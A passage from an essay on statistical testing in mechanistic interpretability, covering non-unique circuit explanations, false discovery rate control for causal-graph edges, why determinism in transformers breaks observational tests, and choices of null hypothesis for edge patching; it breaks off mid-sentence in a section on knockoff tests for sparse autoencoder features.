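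The remaining failure is to claim something other than what the test estimated, as when someone reads the probe on random BERT as evidence of computation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with patching. A team patches a set of components, sees the behaviour change, and writes that this set is *the* mechanism. The experiment shows that changing these components is one way to change the behaviour, but not that the behaviour depends on them for any given prompt, or that no other set would do as well. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one reads verbs like "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers may use loosely.

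Lin and Liu (2026) sum up the complaint as "Validation is not identification" in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They argue that a circuit claim based on patching assumes that the circuit includes every causal pathway, that patching does not activate dormant parallel ones, and that the output score captures the behaviour of interest. None of the ten papers they checked had a section stating such assumptions. They report the same for a second sample of 30, but this is much weaker evidence because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal such a section.

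### Underspecification and overdetermination

An explanation can fail to be unique because the evidence is too thin to choose between candidates, which Méloux and colleagues call underspecification. It can also fail to be unique because the network contains several mechanisms that can each produce the behaviour on their own, which they call overdetermination.

Joshi and colleagues illustrate underspecification with an autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few coordinates and reconstructs the data from them. Suppose one autoencoder has a coordinate s for speech and a coordinate m for music. A second autoencoder could store s + m and s − m instead, and its decoder could recover s and m by adding, subtracting and halving. Both reconstruct every input equally well, so reconstruction error cannot show whether "speech" is one of the network's concepts or a convenient label for one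 of many possible mixtures. Interpretability researchers usually add a preference for sparse solutions, in which few coordinates are active at once. This excludes many mixtures, but several sparse solutions can still do about equally well.

For overdetermination, Méloux and colleagues construct a network with one input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes that both copy it:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B.

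Nodes A and B both equal X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so Y always equals X. A circuit with only A, and B set to zero, still outputs X. So does a circuit with only B, and so does one with both. All three are perfectly faithful. Asking for the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, and no rule that treats the two nodes alike can break it, since swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

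Suppose a researcher tests the connections from A and B to the output by setting them to zero one at a time. The output never changes, however many inputs the researcher uses. Both null hypotheses are true, because each connection has an effect of exactly zero under this intervention, and BH returns an empty list. The false discovery rate is zero, but the list omits every route by which the input reaches the output. The backup heads in the indirect object circuit are a milder case of this problem.

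### Counting every explanation of a small network

Researchers can only find out how often explanations fail to be unique by checking every candidate, which is impossible in a language model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used networks small enough for a complete search. They trained MLPs to compute logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

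They searched in both directions that researchers commonly take. In the direction they call "where-then-what", they listed every subnetwork and kept those that computed XOR without error. For each of these circuits, they looked for interpretations, which assign a logic gate to every neuron and specify which activation values count as 0 and which as 1. They accepted an interpretation if it was consistent, meaning that running the neurons and then translating the result into 0s and 1s gave the same answer as translating the inputs first and then applying the gates.

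This search found 85 perfect circuits with about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 combinations for a network with six hidden neurons.

In the other direction, "what-then-where", the researchers started with a candidate algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that could be carrying out its steps. More than one algorithm computes XOR. For example, one checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, while another checks separately for "first only" and "second only". To test a match, the researchers changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the neurons, and compared the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these comparisons in which the outputs agree. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly, with 159 perfect mappings onto the neurons.

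The median number of explanations from the circuit-first search rose from 38 in the smallest networks to about 910,000 in the largest, and no network had exactly one. A network trained on images of handwritten digits had 3,209 valid circuits.

These totals probably overstate the disagreement somewhat, since some of the 85 circuits are likely to be copies of others with harmless edges added. But many incompatible circuits remain even among those that are both faithful and minimal, so preferring small circuits does not solve the problem. Better sampling does not solve it either, because XOR has only four possible inputs and a faithfulness test cannot separate circuits that all have zero error on them.

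Méloux, Portet and colleagues also found multiple explanations in networks with random weights. They included only random networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so a circuit that reproduces the computation is a correct finding about the network. The comparison with the dead salmon is therefore weaker than it looks, because the salmon was not actually judging emotions. This result suggests that training is not needed to produce multiple explanations.

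It's unclear how far the counts carry over to language models, which are much larger and learn many tasks at once, but the evidence so far suggests that the problem persists. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with the same function in language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. The alternatives may also differ in more than structure, since those that Mahale compared were not functionally interchangeable.

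### Does the circuit have to be unique?

A common reply is that nobody needs a unique explanation. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and expect the best choice to vary with the researcher's purpose. Joshi and colleagues report that Neel Nanda and colleagues took a similar view in 2025, arguing that researchers should pick measurable tasks that stand in for their ultimate goal and judge methods by the results. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues are pragmatists themselves and write that no single explanation of a network is correct for all purposes.

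I would expect this reply to work better for prediction than for control, and the small network with two copies shows the difference.

The circuit with only A predicts the output perfectly as long as nobody interferes with the network. Disabling A changes nothing, because B still carries the input, so knowing one sufficient circuit is not enough to switch the behaviour off.

Joshi and colleagues object more generally that success on a stand-in task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail on the real one. They cite edits to a model's stored facts that stop working when someone paraphrases the question. People who believe in a single true algorithm face the same requirement, because they need evidence that rules out the alternatives.

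A more hopeful reply is that richer interventions can rule out some of the competing explanations. In the network with two copies, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues add interventions that force one node to 1 whatever the input. If an explanation that leaves out a node is right, forcing that node should have no effect.

| | No intervention | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | X | 1 | 1 |
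| Circuit with A only | X | 1 | X |
| Circuit with B only | X | X | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network in every column. Tests of single connections would now also succeed, because forcing either node to 1 changes the output whenever X is 0. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

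As long as at least one candidate matches the network exactly under every intervention, adding interventions can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. Knowing which interventions to add is difficult. It was easy in the example because the designers knew where the two pathways were, but redundant pathways in a large network may appear only in certain contexts, and Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues call the search for interventions that separate them an open problem. The 159 mappings in the XOR network had already passed a fairly demanding set of interventions. A wider range of interventions also takes more data, and testing each edge under each intervention multiplies the number of hypotheses. When several explanations remain, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues want researchers to report the whole set, for example by stating that either pathway is sufficient.

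"The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" still recommends testing every finding against an explicit null, such as the same architecture with random weights, and presents its proposal as an extension of the tests by Shi and colleagues. It calls the removal of dead salmons "a very low bar", but one that interpretability claims should clear. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value of 1/21, or about 0.048, which suffices for one claim about one circuit. To publish 300 of GPT-2 small's edges at an FDR of 10%, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs p-values of about 0.0009 or less. If each edge's p-value came from a comparison with random networks, that would take more than a thousand of them.

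Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues also concede that once a researcher has fixed the model, the prompts and the intervention, the average effect of patching a component is a single, identifiable number. They object to the further step of declaring that a component with a large effect is where the mechanism resides. A test of whether one edge effect is zero therefore has a definite right answer, even in a network with thousands of equally faithful circuits.

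## Can tests for causal graph edges be used inside a network?

Statisticians already test single edges of causal graphs, mostly in networks of genes or brain regions, where they can observe the variables but often can't change them. Some of their methods also control the false discovery rate across the whole graph. A computational graph is a causal graph too, but these methods would fail if a researcher used only recorded activations, such as those of GPT-2 small on thousands of prompts. The methods rely on random variation at every node, and a neural network has none. Several parts of them still work when the p-values come from patching.

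### Testing one edge from observations

An unusually flexible test comes from Shi, Zhou and Li (2021), in *Testing Directed Acyclic Graph via Structural, Supervised and Generative Adversarial Learning*. (This is a different Shi from the one who tested six published circuits.) They assume that the graph has no loops and that each variable X_j follows

X_j = f_j(parents of X_j) + ε_j.

The parents of X_j are the variables with an arrow into it, and f_j can be any continuous function of them. The random error ε_j has mean zero and is independent of the errors at all other variables. When the variables are brain regions, it represents activity that the other recorded regions do not explain. The null hypothesis for the edge from k to j is that k is not a parent of j.

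An obvious test for an edge between X_k and X_j can report edges that don't exist. It checks whether the two are conditionally independent given all the other variables, meaning that X_k doesn't help predict X_j once the others are known. Suppose a ball game and rain can each cause a traffic jam, and neither affects the other. On a day with a jam, someone who learns there was no game has good reason to think it rained. The game and the rain are therefore dependent given the traffic, so the test would connect them.

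The dependence appears because the jam is a common descendant, a variable downstream of both. Shi, Zhou and Li therefore condition on a set M that contains all the parents of j and none of its descendants. They prove that if k is upstream of j, it is a parent of j exactly when X_k still carries information about X_j after conditioning on the rest of M.

To measure that information, the analyst predicts X_j from the variables in M other than k and keeps the residual, the part that the prediction misses. The analyst does the same for X_k and averages the product of the two residuals:

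I = E[(X_j − E[X_j | M without k]) × (X_k − E[X_k | M without k])].

If k is not a parent of j, the residual of X_j is noise independent of the residual of X_k, so I is zero. If k is a parent, the part of X_k that the other variables do not predict usually shows up in X_j as well, and I differs from zero. All the evidence for an edge comes from that part of X_k.

The product can still average to zero for a real edge. For example, if X₃ = X₁² + X₂ + ε₃ and X₁ is symmetric around zero, positive and negative values of X₁ of the same size raise X₃ equally, so their contributions to the average cancel. To detect these edges, Shi, Zhou and Li replace X_k with 2,000 sine and cosine transformations of it and use the one with the largest standardised result. Picking the largest of 2,000 would normally inflate the result, so they choose the transformation on one half of the data and compute the final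 statistic on the other. They then swap the halves and double the smaller of the two p-values, which is a Bonferroni correction for two tests. Neural networks supply the predictions, which can be fairly rough because the bias in the statistic depends on the product of the two prediction errors, and that product is small when both errors are moderately small.

The analyst also needs to know which variables are upstream of j, so the method first estimates a graph and then conditions on the estimated ancestors of j. The proof requires that, with enough data, this set almost certainly contains every parent of j and no descendant. This is easier than getting every edge right, but the condition often failed in the simulations. For the four nodes that Shi, Zhou and Li checked in one 50-variable model, it held in 2.2% to 44% of 500 runs. Even so, for six absent edges into those nodes, the test gave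 a false positive in 1.2% to 5.0% of runs at the 5% level. They explain that missing a parent does little harm if its effects are weak, and that wrongly including some descendants is harmless too.

Observational data sometimes cannot determine the causal order of the variables. Shi, Zhou and Li give an example with three binary variables in which the graphs 2 → 1 → 3 and 3 → 1 → 2 fit the same data equally well. Their test for an edge from 1 to 2 gives a p-value of 1 if the first step happened to estimate 2 → 1 → 3, and rejects the null hypothesis if it estimated 3 → 1 → 2.

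The paper's theorems on error rates cover one edge at a time. For a whole graph, the paper applies standard BH to the p-values at a level of 5%. Its example uses brain scans of people who listened to stories and solved arithmetic problems, with 16,002 possible directed edges between 127 brain regions. Within the network for attention and problem solving, the method found 27 edges among 28 people with perfect scores and 22 among 28 low scorers. The paper does not prove that BH keeps the FDR below 5% in this setting, where all the p-values for one group come from the same scans.

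### Controlling the FDR for a whole graph

Most work on the FDR of whole causal graphs builds on the PC algorithm, named after its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with an edge between every pair of variables and removes an edge as soon as it finds the pair independent conditional on some set of other variables. It then works out the directions of as many remaining edges as it can. The usual version runs each test at a 5% or 1% error level, without correcting for the number of tests.

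Li and Wang (2009), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate of the Association/Causality Structure*, give the example of a network of 100 genes with 150 real connections. An algorithm that found 90% of the real connections and accepted 5% of the absent ones would produce a list in which 64% of the connections are false.

Li and Wang's remedy uses the many tests that the PC algorithm runs on each pair of variables. If two variables have no edge between them, at least one conditioning set makes them independent, though the analyst doesn't know which. Li and Wang therefore keep the largest p-value across these tests. When there is no edge, this value can fall below a cut-off t only if the p-value for the correct set does too, which has probability at most t. The largest p-value is therefore a valid but conservative p-value for the edge, and they feed these values into an FDR procedure.

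They prove that this controls the FDR as the sample grows, under the strong conditions that the number of variables stays fixed, the power of the tests approaches 1, and the data are faithful to the graph. Faithfulness means that every conditional independence in the data follows from the pattern of arrows rather than from coincidence. The guarantee covers whether two variables are connected but not the direction of the arrow. *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate for the PC Algorithm* (Strobl, Spirtes and Visweswaran, 2016) extends the approach to directed edges by bounding a p-value for each one. Its guarantee also assumes faithfulness and tests that never miss a real dependence.

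A limit on false positives requires the absence of false negatives because the PC algorithm conditions only on variables that are still neighbours in its current graph. If it wrongly removes a real edge, it may never run the test that would have removed a false one. Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*, construct a case with four variables in which the direct effects of X₁ on X₃ and X₄ exactly cancel its effects through X₂. Since X₁ looks independent of both X₃ and X₄, the algorithm deletes its edges to them. X₃ and X₄ are independent only given X₁ and X₂ together, but the algorithm no longer conditions on X₁, so it keeps a false edge between X₃ and X₄.

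Jahn and colleagues designed a version of the PC algorithm that tolerates such mistakes. It first learns an undirected graph of which variables remain related given all the rest. For each pair, it then tests every conditioning set within a chosen distance of either variable in that graph, and applies a modified form of BH that allows for dependent p-values. Where the tests give conflicting evidence about directions, it marks the arrows as ambiguous. Their bound is

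expected FDR ≤ (Δ + 1)α + p,

where Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has in the true graph, α is the level of the testing step, and p is the probability that the first step misses an edge of the true undirected graph. The factor Δ + 1 reflects their broader notion of a false discovery, which includes wrong directions. They count how many edges an analyst would have to delete before the graph stopped implying dependences that the true graph rules out. One wrong edge can lead to several wrong arrows around it, so the repair may also cost up to Δ real edges at one of its ends. If the output leaves arrows ambiguous and so represents several graphs, the bound applies to the best of them.

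This is a considerable improvement because the bound holds for finite samples, does not require high power, and needs only a weak form of faithfulness. However, it assumes linear relations with Gaussian noise. The output can also be uninformative. On measurements from a light tunnel, a physical test device with 11 variables and a known causal graph, the algorithm often did not determine the directions of the edges.

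### A network has no noise

All of these guarantees apply to variables that have their own random errors. In a transformer, the prompt and the weights determine every activation, apart from tiny rounding differences. (A chatbot may choose its next token at random, but it does so after the last node of the graph.) Activations therefore vary only because the prompts vary, and in the equation for X_j, the error ε_j is zero at every node after the input.

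A network with three nodes is enough to show the consequence. Let X be the input, K an earlier component and J a later one that can read both:

K = g(X), J = f(X, K).

To test the edge from K to J, the analyst has to condition on J's other parent, X. But anyone who knows X also knows K, and therefore J:

K − E[K | X] = g(X) − g(X) = 0,

J − E[J | X] = f(X, g(X)) − f(X, g(X)) = 0.

Both residuals are zero on every prompt, so I = 0. Transforming K with sines and cosines doesn't help, because a function of K is just as predictable from X. The calculation doesn't use the function f, so I is zero whether J depends on K heavily or not at all.

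The standard error of the statistic is also zero, so the standardised version is 0/0. Shi, Zhou and Li's theorem excludes this case by requiring a minimum variance. The software would probably still return a number, because the fitted prediction of K from X would be slightly wrong and the residuals would not be exactly zero. That number would reflect fitting error and could be significant even for an edge that has no effect.

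A better test on the same recordings wouldn't solve the problem either, because networks with different edges can produce identical recordings. Suppose K = X² in two networks. In network A, J adds K to X. In network B, J computes X + X² directly from X, without using K. The last two columns show what happens to J when a researcher replaces the value of K that reaches J with K's value from another prompt.

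| X | K | J in A and in B | Replacement for K | J in A after patching | J in B after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 12 |

Only network A has an edge from K to J, but without patching, the two networks agree on every input. Shi, Zhou and Li's proof depends on the assumption that the distribution of the data fits only one graph, and here it fits two. Patching a single prompt is enough to tell the networks apart.

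The same argument applies to almost every edge of GPT-2 small. Each component can read the input and the outputs of all components in earlier layers, so everything that goes into k is also available to any later j. j's other sources therefore determine k's output exactly. The exceptions are the 445 edges that leave the input node, because the input is not computed from anything else in the graph. The other 32,046 of the 32,491 edges have a residual of exactly zero.

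Using separate nodes for each token position only partly avoids this problem. An MLP takes input only from its own position, so its other sources need not include everything that went into an attention head. But those sources are vectors of hundreds of numbers that differ from prompt to prompt, so knowing them would usually be enough to identify the prompt, which determines the head's output. Separate nodes would not help with Shi, Zhou and Li's procedure anyway, because it conditions on all estimated ancestors of j, not only its parents.

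### What determinism does to the PC algorithm

Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) illustrates it with a chain X → Y → Z in which Y is an exact function of X. Because X determines Y, Y and Z are independent given X, and the PC algorithm deletes the real edge between them. It also deletes the edge between X and Z, which are independent given Y, as expected in a chain. This leaves Z with no connections, although Y causes it.

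In a transformer, this would happen on a large scale. Li and Wang's method keeps the largest p-value for each pair, and for nearly every pair of components some conditioning set makes the two exactly independent. A valid test would rarely reject independence there, so most real edges would disappear. An empty list of edges would have an FDR of zero by definition. If some edges survived, the guarantee would not cover them, because it assumes power close to 1 and the actual power is close to zero.

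Random errors at every node would not remove all such failures. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) also lists XOR-type relations among the causes of unfaithful data. If A and B are independent coin flips and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, then Y is independent of A alone and of B alone. The PC algorithm's first tests are unconditional, so it drops both edges in that first step.

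Several researchers have adapted causal discovery to deterministic relations. According to *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021), one early approach removes all deterministic variables and studies the rest, which in a transformer would leave only the input. Later approaches add rules or entropy calculations to detect deterministic relations. According to the same paper, they still only narrow the graph down to a class of graphs that fit the data equally well, so they would not be able to tell network A from network B.

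*Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (2021) gives the general reason. Replacing a deterministic variable with its parents doesn't change any conditional distribution, so the only way to identify the variable's role is to intervene on it and break its dependence on its parents. The paper's method, ENCO, learns from interventions and worked well on test graphs in which every variable was deterministic except those at the ends of the graph.

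### Would the newest bound survive?

Jahn and colleagues' bound fails earlier, at the first step, which estimates an undirected graph. Their model requires every noise variance to be above zero, and they define the graph through the inverse of the variables' covariance matrix. If even one node has zero noise variance, that inverse does not exist and the graph is undefined.

Suppose GPT-2 small were linear and had Gaussian noise at every node. The output receives edges from 157 sources. If all of them have some effect, however small, then Δ is 157 and the bound is 158α + p. To keep the bound under 0.1, α would have to be below 0.1/158, or about 0.0006, even if the first step never failed. With a 5% chance of failure, α would have to be below half of that. The bound would be much more useful in a sparser graph. If no node had more than ten neighbours and the first step never failed, an α of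 0.009 would be enough. But Δ is a property of the true graph, so a researcher would have to know it, or an upper limit for it, before searching for the edges.

Computation is a bigger obstacle, because the number of conditioning sets doubles with each additional neighbour. With 158 nodes, counting the output, there are 12,403 pairs and up to 2¹⁵⁶ conditioning sets for each, which gives up to about 10⁵¹ tests. By contrast, patching every edge takes 32,491 tests, each on a modest number of prompts.

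### What carries over

A network's architecture sends information from earlier layers to later ones, so a researcher knows which components are upstream of j without estimating their order. The condition that failed in most of Shi, Zhou and Li's simulation runs therefore holds automatically, and no edge can point the wrong way. The first step of Jahn and colleagues' algorithm is also unnecessary, because the computational graph already contains every possible edge.

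A known order also makes the factor Δ + 1 unnecessary. Jahn and colleagues need it because one wrong edge can make the directions of others wrong. If a researcher tests each edge against its own null hypothesis, a wrong rejection adds only one false edge. For a target of 10%, the researcher can then apply the correction at a level of 0.1 instead of 0.0006, provided that the correction is valid for the way the p-values depend on one another.

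Interventions replace the conditional independence tests. Jahn and colleagues recommend them for arrows that observations cannot settle, and note that a single intervention on the middle variable resolves each ambiguous group of three. Researchers can intervene more selectively in a network than in a brain or a cell. Changing a gene's activity affects everything downstream of it, so an effect on one target may have passed through other targets first. Edge patching changes what K sends to J and leaves K's other outgoing connections unchanged, as in the table above.

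Shi, Zhou and Li's statistic works again if the researcher supplies the missing noise by adding a random number with mean zero and variance σ² to K as it arrives at J. X then predicts the value that J receives except for the added number, which is the residual. In network A the same number appears in J, so the average product of the residuals is σ², whereas in network B the average is zero. Because the researcher chose the distribution of the noise, nobody has to estimate it with a neural network. This is a small patching experiment, and how far it counts as randomised depends on how the researcher draws the noise and the prompts.

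The correction for multiple testing needs the least adjustment, because BH and related procedures work the same way on p-values from brain scans as on p-values from patching. Jahn and colleagues similarly note that in their own method, only the selection of tests relies on linear Gaussian data, while the testing step needs only valid p-values. Shi, Zhou and Li's data splitting is also worth keeping. A researcher who tries several output scores or replacement values could choose among them on half of the prompts and compute the p-values on the other half.

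One shortcut from this literature, correcting for multiple tests only within each round of revision, looks less safe. Kling (2024), in *Co-Developing Causal Graphs with Domain Experts Guided by Weighted FDR-Adjusted p-values*, proposes that an expert and a statistician draw a causal graph together, attach FDR-adjusted p-values to its edges, and revise it over several rounds. Researchers often refine circuits by hand in a similar way. Kling argues that correcting within each round is enough because few of the null hypotheses are true when an expert has proposed the edges. In a search through 32,491 candidates, most null hypotheses may well be true, and repeated rounds would create many chances to accept false edges.

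The null hypothesis "k is not a parent of j" has to change for transformers. It is worth testing for genes because most pairs have no direct connection, so it is often true. In a transformer, the input to j is a sum that includes the output of k, and j would be completely unaffected by that output only through a very unlikely coincidence in the weights. Taken literally, the null hypothesis is therefore false for practically every edge in the graph, and a list of all 32,491 edges would contain almost no false discoveries.

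## What would make an edge a false discovery?

Suppose that all 300 edges in the list labeled "FDR at most 10%" have some effect on the indirect object task, but that 120 of them change the logit difference by less than 0.02. If the null hypothesis was "this edge has no effect", the list contains no false discoveries. If it was "this edge changes the logit difference by less than 0.02", 40% of the edges are false discoveries. Readers therefore can't interpret the label without knowing the null hypothesis.

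At least four null hypotheses are reasonable for an edge.

| Null hypothesis | What a rejection shows | What the researcher has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The edge has no effect | Patching it changes the score on average | Only the task and the patch |
| The effect is below a stated minimum | The effect is large enough by a stated standard | The minimum |
| The effect is no larger than a random edge's | The edge stands out from others in the same network | The edges to draw from |
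| The effect is no larger than in a network with random weights | Training, and not the architecture alone, produced an effect of this size | The weights to randomise |

### No effect at all

Suppose that patching an edge lowers the logit difference by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts. That is about 0.03% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference of 3.56, and nobody would mention it when explaining how the model picks a name. The usual test divides the average effect by its standard error. With n prompts,

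z = 0.001 / (0.05/√n) = 0.02 × √n.

| Prompts | z | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.046 |
| 100,000 | 6.3 | below one in a billion |

With 100 prompts, the edge looks irrelevant. With 10,000, it passes an uncorrected test, and with about 58,000 or more, it passes even after a Bonferroni correction for 32,491 edges. Samples of this size are realistic, since Wang and colleagues generated 100,000 sentences just to measure the model's average score.

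The test is working correctly here. Since almost every edge has some effect, nearly all rejections are correct. For independent tests, BH at level q limits the FDR to q times the share of null hypotheses that are true. If only 1% of the null hypotheses are true, BH at 10% gives an FDR of at most 0.1%, and the list of discoveries may include most of the graph's edges.

Using fewer prompts shortens the list, but only because the test misses small effects. With 1,000 prompts and the Bonferroni correction, the edge above would need a measured effect of about 0.008 to pass. An edge whose effect varied ten times as much between prompts would need 0.08. A researcher who tests for "no effect" with a moderate sample therefore applies an unstated minimum effect, which is higher for noisier edges.

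### An effect below a stated minimum

The obvious remedy is to state the minimum. Call it δ, and let the null hypothesis be that the average effect is at most δ. The test statistic becomes

z = (average effect − δ) / (standard deviation/√n),

and the test rejects only when z is large and positive. The p-value assumes that the true effect is exactly δ, since that is the case in which a false rejection is most likely. Because some edges work against the right answer, a researcher can run the same test in the other direction and double the smaller p-value.

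The next table gives expected z-values for two edges with a standard deviation of 0.05, first against zero and then against a minimum of 0.01.

| True effect | Null hypothesis | 100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | no effect | 0.2 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 0.001 | at most 0.01 | −1.8 | −18 | −57 |
| 0.012 | no effect | 2.4 | 24 | 76 |
| 0.012 | at most 0.01 | 0.4 | 4 | 12.6 |

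Against zero, both edges eventually pass. Against the minimum, more data separates them.

Edges just above the minimum take many prompts to confirm, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. Asiaee applies a one-sided test of this kind to whole circuits for the indirect object task, where the minimum is the share of the model's normal behaviour that the circuit must restore. Establishing that the true share is at least 95% took 357 prompts for a 13-head circuit that restored an estimated 97.2%, and 1,545 for a 7-head circuit that restored an estimated 95.9%. Asiaee suggests FDR control over many components as future work.

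That score would need to change before anyone used it on single edges. Asiaee's guarantees require bounded scores, so the recovery on each prompt is cut off at 0 and 1. The cut-off at 0 would make an edge with no average effect appear to have a positive one. If the edge's recovery were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, replacing the negative values with zero would raise the average to about 0.02.

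Deciding who sets δ is harder. Researchers now mostly choose cut-offs for the circuit as a whole. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, they generally rank the edges and keep the smallest top group that reaches a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%. The weakest edge in such a circuit may have a large or tiny effect, depending on how strong the others are. When papers set a threshold for single components, the values vary a lot. *APP* (2025), which speeds up the search for circuits of attention heads, lists 0.001, 0.002, 0.01 and 0.02 for one of its thresholds. If researchers used these values as minimum effects, an edge with an effect of 0.005 would be a true discovery under the first two and a false one under the last two.

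The right minimum, δ, depends on what someone wants to do with the circuit, so statistics can't determine it. A researcher can still make the choice harder to abuse by fixing δ as a share of the model's score before looking at the results. For GPT-2 small, one per cent of the logit difference would be 0.036. Publishing a lower confidence bound for each edge would also let readers apply a different minimum.

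Any minimum for single edges can also discard effects that matter together. Ten thousand edges with an effect of 0.001 each would add up to 10, nearly three times the model's whole logit difference, if their effects simply added. They often won't. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, compare changing two edges into the same component at once with changing each separately. For small changes, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate ones by approximately

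Δ₁ᵀ Q Δ₂,

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in what the two edges deliver, and Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the component's input. Unless this term is zero, the effect of one edge depends on the state of the other. The edge effect in the null hypothesis is the effect of patching that edge alone, and a small value leaves open what happens when other edges change too.

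### No larger than a random edge's effect

A researcher can derive the standard from the network instead of choosing a number, as Shi and colleagues did with the random paths they added to circuits. This is sensible because almost any disturbance can change a network's output somewhat.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) shows how much the comparison matters. The paper studies language models that switch to a different answer because the prompt suggests it. Patching three attention heads that read the suggestion reversed 17 of 76 such switches, while patching three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10. The first count looks clearly different from zero, but if the two counts came from separate samples, the difference between them would have a p-value of about 0.14. They came from the same 76 cases, so a paired test would be better, and one random set gives little information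 about how much random sets vary. The paper has better evidence in a follow-up, which held a second group of heads at their biased values while patching the three chosen heads. This reversed only 1 switch, so nearly all of the chosen heads' effect had passed through the second group.

Whole circuits have a similar baseline. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that randomly constructed circuits score around 0.1 to 0.2 on its faithfulness measure for two sets of exam questions, though one might expect them to score 0.

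However, a test against a random-edge null only compares edges with each other, so it can rank them but can't determine how many matter. Suppose an edge must have a larger effect than 90% of the edges in GPT-2 small to pass. With enough prompts to measure every effect precisely, about 3,249 edges will pass, a tenth of the total, whether the behaviour depends on five edges or twenty thousand.

Drawing the random edges only from outside a proposed circuit avoids this fixed number, but it makes the standard depend on the proposal. Layers also matter, because if edges in late layers tend to have larger effects on the output, a late edge may have a larger effect than most edges in the graph and still be ordinary for its position. Wang handled this in a map of GPT-2 small by comparing pairs of heads at the same distance.

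### No larger than in a network with random weights

All the edges in the same network may owe part of their effect to the architecture. Comparing the network with untrained copies of itself can reveal this. Méloux and colleagues give the general test in an appendix to the dead salmon paper. The analyst computes a statistic T for the trained network, repeats the whole analysis on B networks with the same architecture and random weights, and calculates

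p = (1 + number of random networks with T at least as large) / (B + 1).

They tried it on three tasks, using probes and B = 100. On the sentiment task, no layer of BERT did significantly better than its random versions, but the trained model's advantage still tended to grow in later layers.

The second task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 sentences. BERT's middle layers gave the best results, and only those layers beat the random versions significantly. Much of the information is already in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the network's input, and random layers preserve it.

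For the third, they trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the later layers. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers this fell to about 38%, and the final layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones. The choice of weights to randomise determines what the test measures. If they had randomised the embeddings too, the test would have credited the trained layers with location information that the embeddings already contained.

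None of these experiments involved edges, and I suspect that full randomisation would be too easy a test for them. A random network should not systematically favour "Mary" over "John", so its logit difference should average close to zero, and so should the effect of patching any of its edges. Almost any edge in the trained network would then seem to have a large effect, much as it does against a null of no effect.

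A narrower comparison would be more informative. Méloux and colleagues also suggest resetting a single block of the network or using a partly trained version. If a researcher had a version from just before the model learned the task, an edge whose effect was as large there as in the fully trained model would be a poor candidate for the mechanism.

Testing thousands of edges this way needs many random networks, but pooling edges could reduce the number. Heads within a layer are interchangeable before training, so each random network supplies 144 comparable connections for any pair of layers in GPT-2 small. These connections provide less information than 144 independent draws because they come from the same network.

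### The knockoff study

The closest published work to an FDR-controlled circuit test concerns features instead of edges. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a recognisable concept. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) selected 129 of 512 features at a target FDR of 10%.

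The study used the language model Pythia-70M and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for one of the model's layers. Enkhbayar ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through the model, kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, and asked which of them help predict whether a sentence is positive or negative.

The knockoff method answers such questions by giving every feature a fake twin. The twins must meet two conditions:

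- Swapping any features with their twins leaves the joint distribution of all the features and twins unchanged. The twins therefore have the same correlations with other features as the originals do.
- Given the real features, the twins carry no information about the labels. Generating them without looking at the labels is enough to ensure this.

Enkhbayar then fitted one regression to all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero. For feature j, the statistic is

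W_j = |coefficient of the feature| − |coefficient of its twin|.

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to lose to its twin as to beat it, so its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W above t. The method takes the smallest cut-off t for which

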